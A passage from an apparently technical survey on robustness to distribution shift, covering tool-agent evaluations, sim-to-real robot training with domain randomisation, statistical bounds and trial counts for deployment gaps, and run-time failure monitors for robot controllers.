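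In the MUA-RL family, the 14-billion-parameter model had the smallest losses, though it also had the lowest accuracy to begin with, and the losses of the 8- and 32-billion models were nearly equal. These results support a weaker claim than the one made by Zhou and colleagues, who describe MUA-RL as the only family whose largest model lost the least. Each loss has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the small differences in the table mean little. The losses from misleading information may also be slightly off, because those tests leave out one of the five sources of tasks that the normal score includes.

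The training method made a larger difference than size. Of two 3-billion-parameter models built from the same base, the one that learned by copying examples lost 57.7 points after tool errors, and the one trained with reinforcement learning lost 31.5. A third version learned by reinforcement on tasks that contained typing errors, confusing tools and misleading information, but no tool errors. It lost 33.1 points from misleading information, down from 45.0, and 23.1 from tool errors, down from 31.5.

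The model handled tool errors better after training because it gave up less often. In roughly 1,200 attempts, it made no second call in about 240, down from 380, and a wrong second call in about 460, up from 428. Training on difficult requests had apparently made it more likely to try again, even though it had never practised with a broken tool.

*DIVE* (2026), a related study of tool-using agents, also found that variety helped more than quantity. With the training set fixed at 12,000 examples, increasing the number of areas of tool use from one to four improved performance on unfamiliar tasks more than adding examples from a single area did, even when that set grew to 48,000. The extra examples mainly helped with tasks like those already in the data. Reinforcement learning after imitation added 4.6 points when the data covered one area, and its advantage grew as the number of areas increased.

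## Controllers trained in simulation and run on hardware

A robot that learns by trial and error usually practises in a simulator, where falls do no damage and thousands of copies can run at once. When engineers load the trained controller onto hardware, the physics, timing and camera images all change. Varying the simulated physics during training has helped controllers transfer to walking robots, racing drones and some handling tasks, but it is not always enough. In one 2026 comparison, a robot arm trained without any real data succeeded only about 6% of the time.

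### Where the simulator and the robot differ

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, list many sources of mismatch, including these:

| | Typical simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Rigid bodies that touch at points | Materials deform, and friction changes with sliding speed |
| Mass and shape | Fixed values, simplified shapes | Hard to measure, and parts wear |
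| Motors | Full torque at once | Lag, slack in the gears, less torque as battery voltage drops |
| Delay | Almost none | Communication and motor electronics each add some |
| Images | Clean rendering | Lens flare, distortion, uneven noise |

According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), careful modelling can often remove a simulator's errors in the robot's dimensions or joint limits, but contact, friction and motor delay are harder to correct because simulators capture them only partly. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, notes that a simulator often provides an object's exact position, which a real hand has to estimate from imperfect sensors.

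Reinforcement learning can worsen the effect of a modelling error because it selects for whatever earns the most reward, including movements that work only because the simulated physics is wrong.

Aljalbout and colleagues separate the reality gap, which is the mismatch between the simulator and the world, from the performance gap of a controller π:

performance gap = |*J*(π) in simulation − *J*(π) on the robot|

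The performance gap can be small even when the simulation differs from the hardware, because a controller can be insensitive to the differences. However, the gap means little without the success rate on hardware.

### How a short delay can destabilise a robot

Suppose a robot is 10 millimetres from its target, and at each step its controller orders a correction of 80% of the offset it measures. In a simulator without delay, the offset falls from 10 to 2, 0.4 and 0.08 millimetres. On the robot, each command takes two extra steps to arrive:

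next offset = current offset − 0.8 × offset two steps earlier

The offset stays at 10 millimetres until the first command arrives, a delay of only 40 milliseconds at 50 decisions a second. It then goes to 2, −6, −14 and −15.6, because the robot is still receiving corrections for an offset that earlier commands have already removed. Later swings grow, peaking at about 21.5 and then 32 millimetres.

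In this example, the controller eventually settles despite the delay if it corrects less than about 62% of the error at each step. However, smaller corrections make it slower when there is no delay. A controller that corrects 40% at each step then takes ten steps to get within 0.1 millimetres of the target, compared with three for the original.

A controller can avoid much of this compromise by storing its last two commands and subtracting from the measured offset any corrections that haven't taken effect yet. The offset then falls from 10 to 2 to 0.4 as before, but two steps later. This requires the length of the delay, which the controller can measure by issuing a command and counting the steps until the robot moves.

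### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains one controller on many versions of the simulator, in the hope that the real robot will resemble one of them. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers usually do this. The ranges below come from a different team's simulated robot arm that opens a drawer, described in *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

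1. Engineers build a simulator and calibrate it against the real robot.
2. They choose a range for each uncertain quantity. For the drawer, the cabinet's mass varies from 0.8 to 1.2 times its normal value, the drawer's damping from 0.5 to 1.5 times, and the action delay from zero to two steps, or about 33 milliseconds.
3. At the start of each episode, the software draws a value from every range.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the controller to raise its average return across all the episodes. The controller does not receive the drawn values.
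5. The finished controller runs on the robot without further training.

Many of these controllers use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. If the drawer barely moves after an ordinary pull, the controller can infer that the damping is high and pull harder. A controller that receives only the current observation has to use the same compromise for every drawer.

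### OpenAI's robot hand

In 2018 OpenAI used this method to train a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to requested orientations. It trained the hand entirely in simulation, varying friction, object appearance and other properties. The score for each trial was the number of turns the hand completed in a row, up to 50, before it dropped the block or got stuck. The median score was 50 in simulation. On the real hand, over ten trials, it was 13 with a motion-tracking system locating the block and 11.5 with cameras.

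OpenAI also tested simpler versions on the real hand, using motion tracking:

| Training | Median turns in a row |
|---|---|
| No randomisation | 0 |
| Randomisation, controller without memory | 3.5 |
| Randomisation, controller with memory | 13 |

A year later the company trained the same kind of hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, while a conventional program computed which face to turn. Training began with narrow ranges, and the software widened each range whenever the controller performed well enough at the edge of it. On hardware the hand solved 60% of scrambles that needed 15 face rotations and 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26. A controller trained with manually chosen ranges solved none. Each controller had only ten trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between zero and six successes is unlikely to be chance.

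### The cost of a wide range

OpenAI estimated that its controller needed about three years of simulated practice to master the block task without randomisation, and about 100 years to do equally well with it. Randomising over a wide range can also limit a controller's best performance, however long it trains, if it has to move gently enough to cope with every delay in that range.

The 2021 analysis by Chen and colleagues shows when the compromise is acceptable. They measure loss against the best possible controller for the real robot, so a controller that fails everywhere gets no credit. The argument assumes that the real robot behaves exactly like one of *M* simulated versions:

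1. Suppose some strategy with memory loses at most *C* in every version, perhaps by working out which version it is in and then acting accordingly.
2. Ideal randomised training finds the controller with the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most *C*.
3. Its losses over all the versions therefore add up to at most *MC*.
4. No loss can be negative, so the loss in whichever version is real is at most *MC*.

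With 100 versions and *C* = 5, an average loss of at most 5 guarantees only that the loss on any one version is at most 500. The controller can do very badly on one version while the average stays low, and that version may be the real robot.

Chen and colleagues show that, for a task of *H* steps, the total loss *C* grows only about as fast as √*H*, so a run four times as long has roughly twice the total and half the loss per step. This result requires that the controller has memory and that the robot can get from any state to any other within a limited average time. A humanoid that falls and cannot get up breaks the second condition, and the loss can then grow in proportion to the length of the run.

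When parameters vary continuously, there are infinitely many versions, so the bound becomes *C* divided by the probability that a random draw lands close to the real robot, plus a small term for the remaining difference. If there are three parameters and a tenth of each range counts as close, one draw in 1,000 is close on all three. Doubling every range reduces this to one in 8,000 and makes the first term of the bound eight times as large. But if the ranges are too narrow to include the real robot, there is no guarantee.

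This is an upper limit on the loss, so real controllers may do far better. It still gives engineers a reason to measure what they can before randomising the rest. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses a version of this method that uses recordings from the real robot to concentrate the random draws on plausible values. Another option is to change the training objective. Mankowitz and colleagues trained agents against the worst of three simulated versions and reported that this outperformed domain randomisation in simulation.

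### More simulated steps or more simulated variety

Modern simulators can run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors. At real-time speed, 4,000 simulated robots accumulate about 11 years of practice in a day. If they all have the same friction and delay, the controller gets all of that practice on what is effectively one robot.

OpenAI's controller trained without randomisation had already mastered its simulator but achieved a median of zero turns on hardware, so more practice in the same simulator would probably not have helped. CoinRun agents trained on only 100 levels similarly did poorly on new ones. The Rubik's Cube project increased simulated practice to about 13,000 years and also kept widening the randomisation ranges, so its success does not show how much each change contributed.

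The simulator also limits which kinds of variety are available, since no number of friction values will make a rigid object bend.

### Recent results on hardware

Simulation has become a standard way to train robots that move around. Aljalbout and colleagues credit it with four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain, two-legged robots that walk, and drones that beat human champions in races. It probably works well for walking partly because legged robots can rely largely on sensors in their joints and bodies, so training them takes fewer realistic images.

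The choice of sensor also matters when robots handle objects. According to the review, depth measurements usually differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Dynamic Object Manipulation on Conveyor Systems via Optimization Path Shaping*, used this difference to train an arm that picks moving objects off a conveyor. Their controller learned by behaviour cloning, mainly from simulated demonstrations, and its input was coloured 3D points from a depth camera. They added strong noise to the colours at the start of training, so the controller had to learn from shape, then gradually removed the noise so it could use colour where that helped.

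The team ran the arm for seven days in a real canteen that had supplied no training data. It collected tableware more than 10,000 times with a success rate of 97.2%, which works out to about 40 failures a day. This is much stronger evidence than ten trials with a cube, although it covers one task in one place.

### Delay and blur in simulated tests

*RobustRLlib*, released in October 2026, tests how well controllers perform under 273 changes to physics, sensors, actions, timing and scenes. It includes 17 reinforcement-learning methods designed to withstand such changes. All the performance results come from simulation. Across its main set of tests, the robust methods did better than ordinary ones at every strength of change, but their average advantage fell from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the strongest.

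Short delays severely degraded the performance of robots that had to balance. A simulated hopping robot lost about two-thirds of its score when its actions arrived 8 to 16 milliseconds late. With delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds, the two best-scoring policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid, kept it upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of runs. Those policies were scored under a different set of changed conditions, so a team that chose a controller by score alone could have missed the problem.

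In the drawer task, a controller trained with domain randomisation matched the 99.6% success rate of SPiDR-PPO, a method that also penalises unsafe behaviour. But the first controller exceeded the allowed strain on the arm's joint limits in every run, while SPiDR-PPO stayed within it in 84% of runs. On hardware, the first controller might open the drawer just as often but wear out the arm.

*RobustRLlib* also fine-tuned π0.5, a vision-language-action model, to insert a battery into a computer mouse with two arms. Under the strongest changes tested, the model kept 95% of its normal performance with altered gravity but only 33% with image blur. The size of the change to the image was a poor predictor of the drop in performance. Altering the brightness changed the pixels about seven times as much as blurring did, but barely reduced performance. Blur probably removes the fine edges that the controller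 needs to line up the battery.

The team used recordings from a real robot to help judge which changes were realistic. The recordings showed an execution delay of 83 milliseconds, the second of the four strengths tested. The team used the robot only to measure such conditions, so the 95% and 33% figures are not hardware success rates.

### Practising in simulation with real data as an anchor

A controller can encounter real data before its training in simulation ends. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined simulated training with real data in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* and tested the results on a physical Franka arm. To align the simulator, they replayed one recorded movement and adjusted the simulated joints until the gripper's path stayed within about 2 centimetres of the real one. They did not try to match textures or lighting.

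Training had two stages. For a task in which the arm puts objects in a bowl, π0.5 first learned from 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones. It then practised in the simulator by reinforcement learning, while each update also penalised departures from the real demonstrations:

total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + β × error on real demonstrations

Here β sets how strongly the real data holds the controller in place. The team also tested two controllers that learned only by copying, one from real demonstrations and one from the mixture:

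| Training | Familiar conditions | Unseen objects | Unseen starting poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations | 71.9% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 68.8% | 31.3% | 55.0% |
| The mixture, then reinforcement learning | 81.3% | 56.3% | 70.0% |

Retention on unseen objects rose from 35% with real demonstrations alone to 69% with the full method, and retention on unseen starting poses rose from 56% to 86%. The ratio of failure rates improved less, with unseen objects making failures 2.7 times as common with real demonstrations alone and 2.3 times as common with the full method. These results come from hardware, but they cover one task and one trained copy of each controller.

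Without the real-data term in the second stage, success in familiar conditions fell to about 40%, even though performance in the simulator kept improving. Without real data in either stage, success was 6.25%. A controller trained without real data but with varied simulated table and background textures reached only 10.9%. Shi and colleagues used an ordinary colour camera, while the canteen arm also measured depth, which may partly explain why simulated training transferred so much better to the canteen arm. The tasks and training methods also differed, so the comparison can't show whether depth made the difference.

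Practising in simulation helped π0.5 more than copying a similar amount of simulated data. In a drawer-opening task with 20 real demonstrations, copying the real and simulated demonstrations gave a success rate of 10%. Copying 160,000 steps recorded from a controller trained by reinforcement learning, roughly matching the full method's simulated experience, raised it to 20%. When π0.5 practised for itself, the rate was 65%. Practice let it learn from situations that its own mistakes had created, as DAgger did for the kart driver.

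The gain was smaller when the task needed precision. With a 2-centimetre peg and a hole 2.5 millimetres wider, practice in simulation raised success on the real arm from 32.5% to 42.5%.

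## Measuring and bounding the gap before deployment

Before deployment, engineers have their own test results and often only a rough idea of the conditions the controller will meet. They can put an upper bound on the possible loss in performance by calculating how much the test and deployment conditions differ, or by running trials in conditions like those of deployment. The calculated bounds are usually too loose to be useful. Trials give tighter bounds, but only for conditions like the ones tested.

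### Distances between distributions

Suppose 10% of the kitchens in a robot's tests were dim and the rest bright, but 40% of its customers' kitchens are dim. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of condition *x* in testing and *Q*(*x*) its probability in deployment, the total variation distance is

TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

which here is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

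This distance limits how far the expected return can fall. Let *J*(*x*) be the average return in condition *x*, somewhere between 0 and *R*.

1. The fall is Σ (*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)) *J*(*x*).
2. Conditions that become rarer give positive terms. Their probabilities drop by TV in total, so these terms add up to at most *R* × TV.
3. Conditions that become more common give terms that are negative or zero, which can only reduce the fall.

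fall in expected return ≤ *R* × TV

If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the robot's success rate can fall by at most 30 percentage points. It would fall that far only if the robot always succeeded in bright kitchens and always failed in dim ones. If it succeeds 95% of the time in bright kitchens and 60% in dim ones, its overall rate falls from 91.5% to 81%.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio:

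KL = Σ *Q*(*x*) log(*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*))

By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2), so the fall in return is at most *R*√(KL/2). For the kitchens, KL is 0.31, which gives a limit of 39 points, looser than the direct limit. KL is still convenient because it adds up over independent parts of a situation and has simple formulas for many standard distributions. But it is infinite if deployment includes anything that had no chance of occurring in testing.

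The Wasserstein distance also reflects how similar the conditions are. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn *P* into *Q*. If moving a condition by one unit changes the return by at most *L*, the average return falls by at most *L* times the Wasserstein distance. Suppose every test used a camera in the same position, and a customer's camera sits 2 millimetres lower. TV is then 1 and KL is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is 2 millimetres. If each millimetre lowers the success rate by at most 3 percentage points, the rate falls by at most 6 points. *L* is hard to find because a controller whose errors compound can turn a tiny difference into a complete failure.

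Total variation (TV) and KL divergence are almost always useless for bounding the gap with camera images. A camera with one dead pixel may produce images that the training camera never produced, which makes TV equal to 1 even if the controller drives just as well. Engineers can instead compare a summary of the images, such as average brightness, but the bound then ignores any other change that affects the controller.

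Long runs cause a similar problem. Suppose a worn joint changes the distribution of the robot's next state by a TV of 0.001 at every step. The limit on the TV between whole runs is the sum over the steps, so it reaches 1 after 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds at 50 decisions a second. After that the bound permits any result at all. (The horizon-free result for cloning avoided this sum by bounding the Hellinger distance between whole trajectories directly.)

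All these bounds require knowing how deployment differs from testing. More recordings from both environments improve the estimate of the distance between them but don't reduce that distance. A larger controller doesn't change the TV or KL between the two environments, though it may lower *L* if it responds more smoothly.

### A classifier as a measuring instrument

Nobody can write down the probability of every camera image, but engineers can train a classifier to tell the two sources apart. They mix equal numbers of images from training and deployment, then measure how often the classifier identifies the source of images it has not seen. The best possible classifier would be right with probability ½(1 + TV), so for any classifier

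TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 80% means that TV is at least 0.6. An accuracy of 50% could mean that the sources are identical or that the classifier is too weak to see the difference.

The bound on return needs an upper limit on TV, but this method gives only a lower limit, so it can reveal a shift but cannot rule one out. A larger classifier with more images will usually find more differences, including harmless ones such as the dead pixel, so the estimate tends to rise with scale. If a person was driving when the camera recorded the deployment images, they also contain none of the shift that the new controller will cause.

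The classifier can also help estimate the success rate in deployment. If it gives an image a probability *c* of coming from deployment, *c*/(1 − *c*) estimates how many times as common that kind of image is in deployment as in testing. A dim kitchen would get *c* = 0.8 and a ratio of 4, while a bright one would get a ratio of two-thirds. Multiplying each test result by its ratio before averaging gives the 81% success rate calculated above, without any trials in customers' homes. This works only if the tests included some dim kitchens, and if the customers' dim kitchens are no harder than the ones tested.

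### Estimating a new controller's return from old logs

Importance weighting applies the same idea to a change of controller. The probability of a recorded run is the product of the controller's probabilities for its actions and the world's probabilities for what followed. Dividing the new controller's product by the old one's cancels everything that depends on the world, leaving a weight for each run:

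weight = product over all steps of π_new(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ) / π_old(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ)

The average of weight × return over the logged runs is then an unbiased estimate of the new controller's return.

Suppose the old controller chose between two actions with equal probability, and the new one chooses the first action 60% of the time. Each choice of the first action multiplies a run's weight by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each choice of the second multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A typical run has about half of each, so its weight shrinks by a factor of 0.96 every two steps. The average weight is always 1, so rare runs must have enormous weights.

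| Steps in a run | Typical weight | Largest possible weight | Value of 1,000 logged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 6.2 | about 676 runs |
| 100 | 0.13 | 83 million | about 20 runs |
| 300 | 0.002 | 6 × 10²³ | less than one run |

The last column estimates how many runs by the new controller would be equally informative. It equals 1,000 divided by the average squared weight, which is 1.04^*T* for *T* steps.

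More logs help in direct proportion, but the number needed grows exponentially with the length of the run. Model size doesn't appear in the formula, though a more deterministic controller is harder to evaluate. If the logged controller chose the first action half the time at each step and the new controller always chose it, only about 1 in 1,024 ten-step runs would count toward the estimate.

The method accounts for self-induced shift because it weights complete runs. But the cancellation requires the world to behave in deployment as it did in the log, so it fails in a new city or with a worn motor. The old controller must also have had some chance of taking every action that the new one takes. Finally, the method requires the old controller's action probabilities, which logs of human driving don't record.

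### How many trials are enough

Trials can bound a controller's failure rate without a formula describing the shift. If a controller fails each trial with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. At that confidence level, showing 99% reliability takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing 99.9% takes 2,995. If one trial fails, showing 99% takes 473 trials in total.

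With some failures, a common choice is the Wilson interval, for which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives the formula. If *p̂* is the observed success rate and *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval is

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 45 successes in 50 trials, *p̂* is 0.9. The numerator is 0.938 ± 0.092 and the denominator is 1.077, so the interval runs from 78.6% to 95.7%. The true failure rate could be as low as 1 in 23 or as high as 1 in 5. With 9 successes in 10 trials, the interval would run from 60% to 98%.

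The gap is harder to measure than either success rate because the errors in both rates add to its uncertainty. If a controller succeeds in 45 of 50 familiar trials and 40 of 50 shifted ones, its success rate fell by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14, so the test has not shown that there is a gap. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 trials of each controller at the usual 5% significance level.

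Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, calculated bounds of this kind for cloned controllers in new conditions. They trained a robot to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table, then tested it 50 times in each of two altered scenes. With another red object in view, it succeeded 4 times, giving a 95% lower bound of 3.5% on its success rate. With objects of other colours, it succeeded 38 times, giving a lower bound of 64.1%. A customer who needed a 60% success rate could therefore accept the controller only for the second scene.

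The researchers had guessed which scene would be harmful, but they warn that such guesses are unreliable. In simulation, repainting a can and the floor badly degraded one controller's performance, while repainting a cube hardly affected another's.

The calculation treats the controller as a black box, so only more trials can tighten the bound, whatever the controller's size or training data. A more reliable controller needs more trials to show how it fails, because one that fails once in 1,000 runs will usually pass a 299-run test without failing.

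Vincent and colleagues state that the bounds are valid only for the environment in which the trials were run. The trials must also be independent and identically distributed. This condition fails if the room darkens at sunset during testing, or if an engineer keeps running trials until the results look good. *Physical AI* adds that shared equipment and operators can make trials correlated. Fifty trials in one kitchen may give a good estimate of performance there but a very poor one for kitchens in general.

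### Stopping a comparison early

An engineer who compares two controllers over 50 trials, finds no clear difference and adds 20 more has a higher chance of a false result than the stated error rate. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that allows checking after every trial. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of trials in advance. For each trial, software then calculates which pairs of success counts would be so unlikely between equally good controllers that testing can stop. It spreads a total 5% chance of a false verdict evenly over the trials and checks that the limit holds whatever success rate the two controllers share.

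The test can also measure the training–deployment gap by comparing one controller in two conditions. A robot cleaning up a spill succeeded in 80% of 50 trials with a familiar towel and mug and in 28% with different ones. The test needed 8 trials in each condition to confirm the drop. Across the team's experiments, it used up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

Smaller gaps still take many trials to detect. Octo, an open robot controller, put a carrot on a plate in 68% of trials when distracting objects appeared a fifth of the time, and in 59% when they appeared two-fifths of the time. After 100 trials in each condition, it was still unclear whether the difference was real. Snyder and colleagues estimate that about 500 would be needed. The distance bound limits the difference without any trials. The two conditions differed only in how often distractors appeared, so the total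 variation distance between them is 0.2 and the success rate can't change by more than 20 percentage points.

Scoring partial success reduces the number of trials needed, because recording that a robot grasped a carrot and then dropped it provides more information than recording only a failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports using up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials.

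### Guarantees for new environments

Trials after training need fresh environments. PAC-Bayes control, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", instead gets a guarantee from the training environments themselves. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, developed it for robots as follows:

1. Before seeing any data, engineers choose a prior *P*₀, which assigns a probability to each possible controller.
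2. They collect *N* training environments, drawn independently from the same source as the future ones.
3. Training produces new probabilities *P*, and the robot draws its controller from these.
4. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a collision. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

expected cost in new environments ≤ training cost + √[(KL(*P*‖*P*₀) + log(2√*N*/δ)) / (2*N*)]

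The KL term penalizes moving far from the prior, which limits how closely the controller can fit the sampled environments. With 50 candidate controllers and equal prior probabilities, KL is at most log 50, or 3.9. For *N* = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the square root is then at most 0.08.

The team tried this on a simulated wheeled robot that steers between cylinders using 20 distance readings. A tighter version of the formula gave these limits:

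| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

Adding environments made the guarantee much tighter but hardly improved the robot's performance. *N* is the number of environments, so a million extra frames from the same 100 would not increase it. Performance is measured by letting the controller act, so the guarantee also covers errors that compound.

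When the team replaced the 50 candidates with a more flexible controller that had ten adjustable parameters, again using 100 environments, the collision rate fell to 7.5% but the guaranteed upper bound on that rate rose to 22.4%. KL is hard to keep small for large networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a tight bound for a very large language model requires compressing everything it learned after pretraining into as few parameters as possible. Even a large pretrained model can stay close to its prior, and so keep KL small, if it needs only a small adjustment.

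The penalty can also improve the controller. A grasping network trained with it on 2,000 simulated objects had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% and succeeded on 82% of new objects, compared with 78% for the same network trained without the penalty.

Majumdar and colleagues trained a controller on 1,000 simulated courses, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% on new courses from the same simulator. They then used it to fly a small drone between real obstacles, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. That is encouraging, but the guarantee does not cover the change to hardware, and 18 successes in 20 flights are compatible with a true rate between 70% and 97%.

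### Allowing for a limited shift

The assumption that deployment breaks most often is that new environments come from the same source as the training ones. Majumdar and colleagues weaken it by asking for the worst cost over every distribution within a KL divergence *B* of the training distribution. If *c* is the expected cost in training conditions, the cost *c*′ after any such shift must satisfy

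*c*′ log(*c*′/*c*) + (1 − *c*′) log((1 − *c*′)/(1 − *c*)) ≤ *B*

The left side is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities *c*′ and *c*. Averaging over environments and then recording only the cost can't increase KL, so the limit *B* still applies.

In the team's test, the training obstacles were mostly small, and the deployment obstacles averaged 11 centimetres larger in radius, which gave *B* = 0.082. After training on 5,000 environments, the robot was guaranteed a collision rate of at most 19.7% under any shift of that size. Its actual rate with the larger obstacles was about 8.2%.

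Additional training environments make the estimate of *c* more precise but do not change *B*. Even if *c* were known to be exactly 5.5%, the worst case would still be about 17%. Model size matters only through its effect on *c* and the KL penalty. The team could calculate *B* because it had chosen both distributions. A company entering a new country cannot, and a classifier would give it only a lower bound on the size of the shift.

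### Many simulated trials and a few real ones

Simulated trials need few resources, but their average success rate can misstate real performance for trivial reasons. In the Toyota study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation. The simulator stopped each run at a time limit, and applying the same limit to the real runs lowered their success rate to a level similar to the simulated one.

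Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct such errors by running some tests twice, once in each world. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average over many simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

If the robot's simulated average is 75%, and in the paired tests it scored 70% in reality and 78% in simulation, subtracting the 8-point gap from the simulated average gives an estimated real score of 67%. This correction removes the simulator's average bias. The interval is narrower than one based on the real tests alone only if the differences within pairs vary less than the real results do.

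The team tested a controller that had learned to pick up a tomato on 60 other objects, with five real trials each. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% interval from 18.7 points to 16, which reduced the number of hardware tests needed for the same precision by more than a quarter. For a version of π0, the reduction was about 20% when real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59. When the team left out the hardest starting position, the correlation dropped to about zero and the reduction disappeared. Beyond a certain point, more simulation doesn't narrow the interval, because the correction from simulated to real scores is still uncertain.

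Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators without pairing any trials. For each candidate success rate μ, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against that candidate before every real trial. A result *y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, multiplies the money by

1 + λ(*y* − μ)

where λ is the stake. If μ is the true rate, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The 95% interval consists of the candidates against which the gambler has never reached 20.

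The stake is based on the success rate that simulators predict. For the candidate μ = 50%, a simulator that predicts 75% success leads to a stake of 1. Each success then multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5, and eight in a row rule the candidate out. A simulator that predicts 95% success leads to a stake of 1.8, so five successes in a row are enough, but one failure would lose the gambler 90% of the money. As results come in, the method gives more influence to the simulators that predicted them well.

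A bad simulator therefore widens the interval but does not invalidate it, and engineers can stop testing at any time. Averaged over synthetic data and tests of three robots, the intervals were about 52% narrower than those from earlier methods. The reduction was 32% for tests of up to 30 trials and only 10% for tests of up to 10, where narrower intervals are most needed.

Both methods improve with more simulated conditions or simulators, up to the limit set by the real trials, and neither depends on the controller's size. Both also assume that the real trials are a random sample of deployment conditions. If all the real trials took place in bright kitchens, simulating a million dim ones would not extend the guarantee to a real dim kitchen.

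## Detecting unfamiliar situations while the controller runs

Trials before deployment can bound how often a controller will fail, but they don't show which runs will fail. A run-time monitor is software that scores a run at every step and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Monitors can catch most failures in conditions like those used to set them up, but they are less reliable in new conditions. The usual statistical guarantee limits only false alarms.

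### Unfamiliar input without failure, and failure without unfamiliar input

Many monitors check for unfamiliar input, on the assumption that a controller fails when its input differs from its training data. Unfamiliar input and failure often occur together, but a controller can also handle unfamiliar input correctly or fail on familiar input.

In one of Agia's simulated tests, two mobile robots had to close a box. When the box had unfamiliar dimensions, the controller still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three monitors measured how far the robots' observations were from those of earlier successful runs. They raised an alarm in every one of these successes, because the boxes were unfamiliar even though the controller could handle them.

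A robot can also fail when everything in view is familiar. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, studied failures such as picking up the wrong item or doing the steps of a task in the wrong order. A robot that lays the fork where the knife belongs is handling familiar objects with familiar movements, so a monitor of images or motion may not detect the mistake. Their monitor tracks each object and compares the objects' paths and relative motion with those in expert demonstrations. On two sets of recorded tasks, its alarms correlated with actual failures at 0.68 and 0.64, compared with 0.22 and 0.33 for the best earlier method. The monitor needs rigid objects that a tracker can tell apart, so it can't be used for tasks such as folding towels.

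More varied training data should make unfamiliarity a worse warning sign, because the controller will succeed in more situations that it has never met.

### Signals a monitor can use

The simplest way to detect an unfamiliar situation is to have a network turn each camera image into a list of numbers, then measure how far that list is from the lists for successful runs. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use a variant in their monitor, FIPER. They leave one small network with random settings and train a second to copy its outputs on observations from successful runs. The second network usually copies those outputs less accurately on unfamiliar observations, because it was not trained on them.

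Disagreement among models is another sign of an unfamiliar situation. Engineers train several copies of a model from different random starting points, and the copies tend to agree where the training data determined the answer and differ elsewhere. Aich and colleagues used this disagreement to weight driving errors. Running several large controllers takes a lot of computation, so some monitors draw several plans from one controller and measure their spread. But a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may produce two good plans that are very different. FIPER therefore measures entropy, which stays fairly low if the plans form a few tight clusters.

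STAC, the monitor in Agia's thesis, checks whether successive plans agree. Suppose a controller plans 16 actions, executes eight and plans again. The last eight actions of the old plan cover the same time steps as the first eight of the new one. STAC samples many plans each time, measures the distance between the old and new sets over those shared steps, and adds up the distances over the run. A robot that keeps switching between going left and going right builds up a high total.

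A world model predicts a robot's next observations from its recent observations and actions. If the model is trained only on successful runs, its predictions should become less accurate or less certain when a run starts to go wrong.

Finally, a small classifier can take as input the controller's internal activations, the numbers its network computes on the way to an action. *SAFE* (2025) introduced one that works across many tasks. It adds less than a millisecond per decision, but it must be trained on both failed and successful runs. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) doesn't need failed runs because it combines two other signals, unusual activations and inconsistent plans.

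### Setting a threshold from 99 successful runs

Conformal prediction turns any of these scores into an alarm with a known false-alarm rate. For a rate of 5%, it works as follows:

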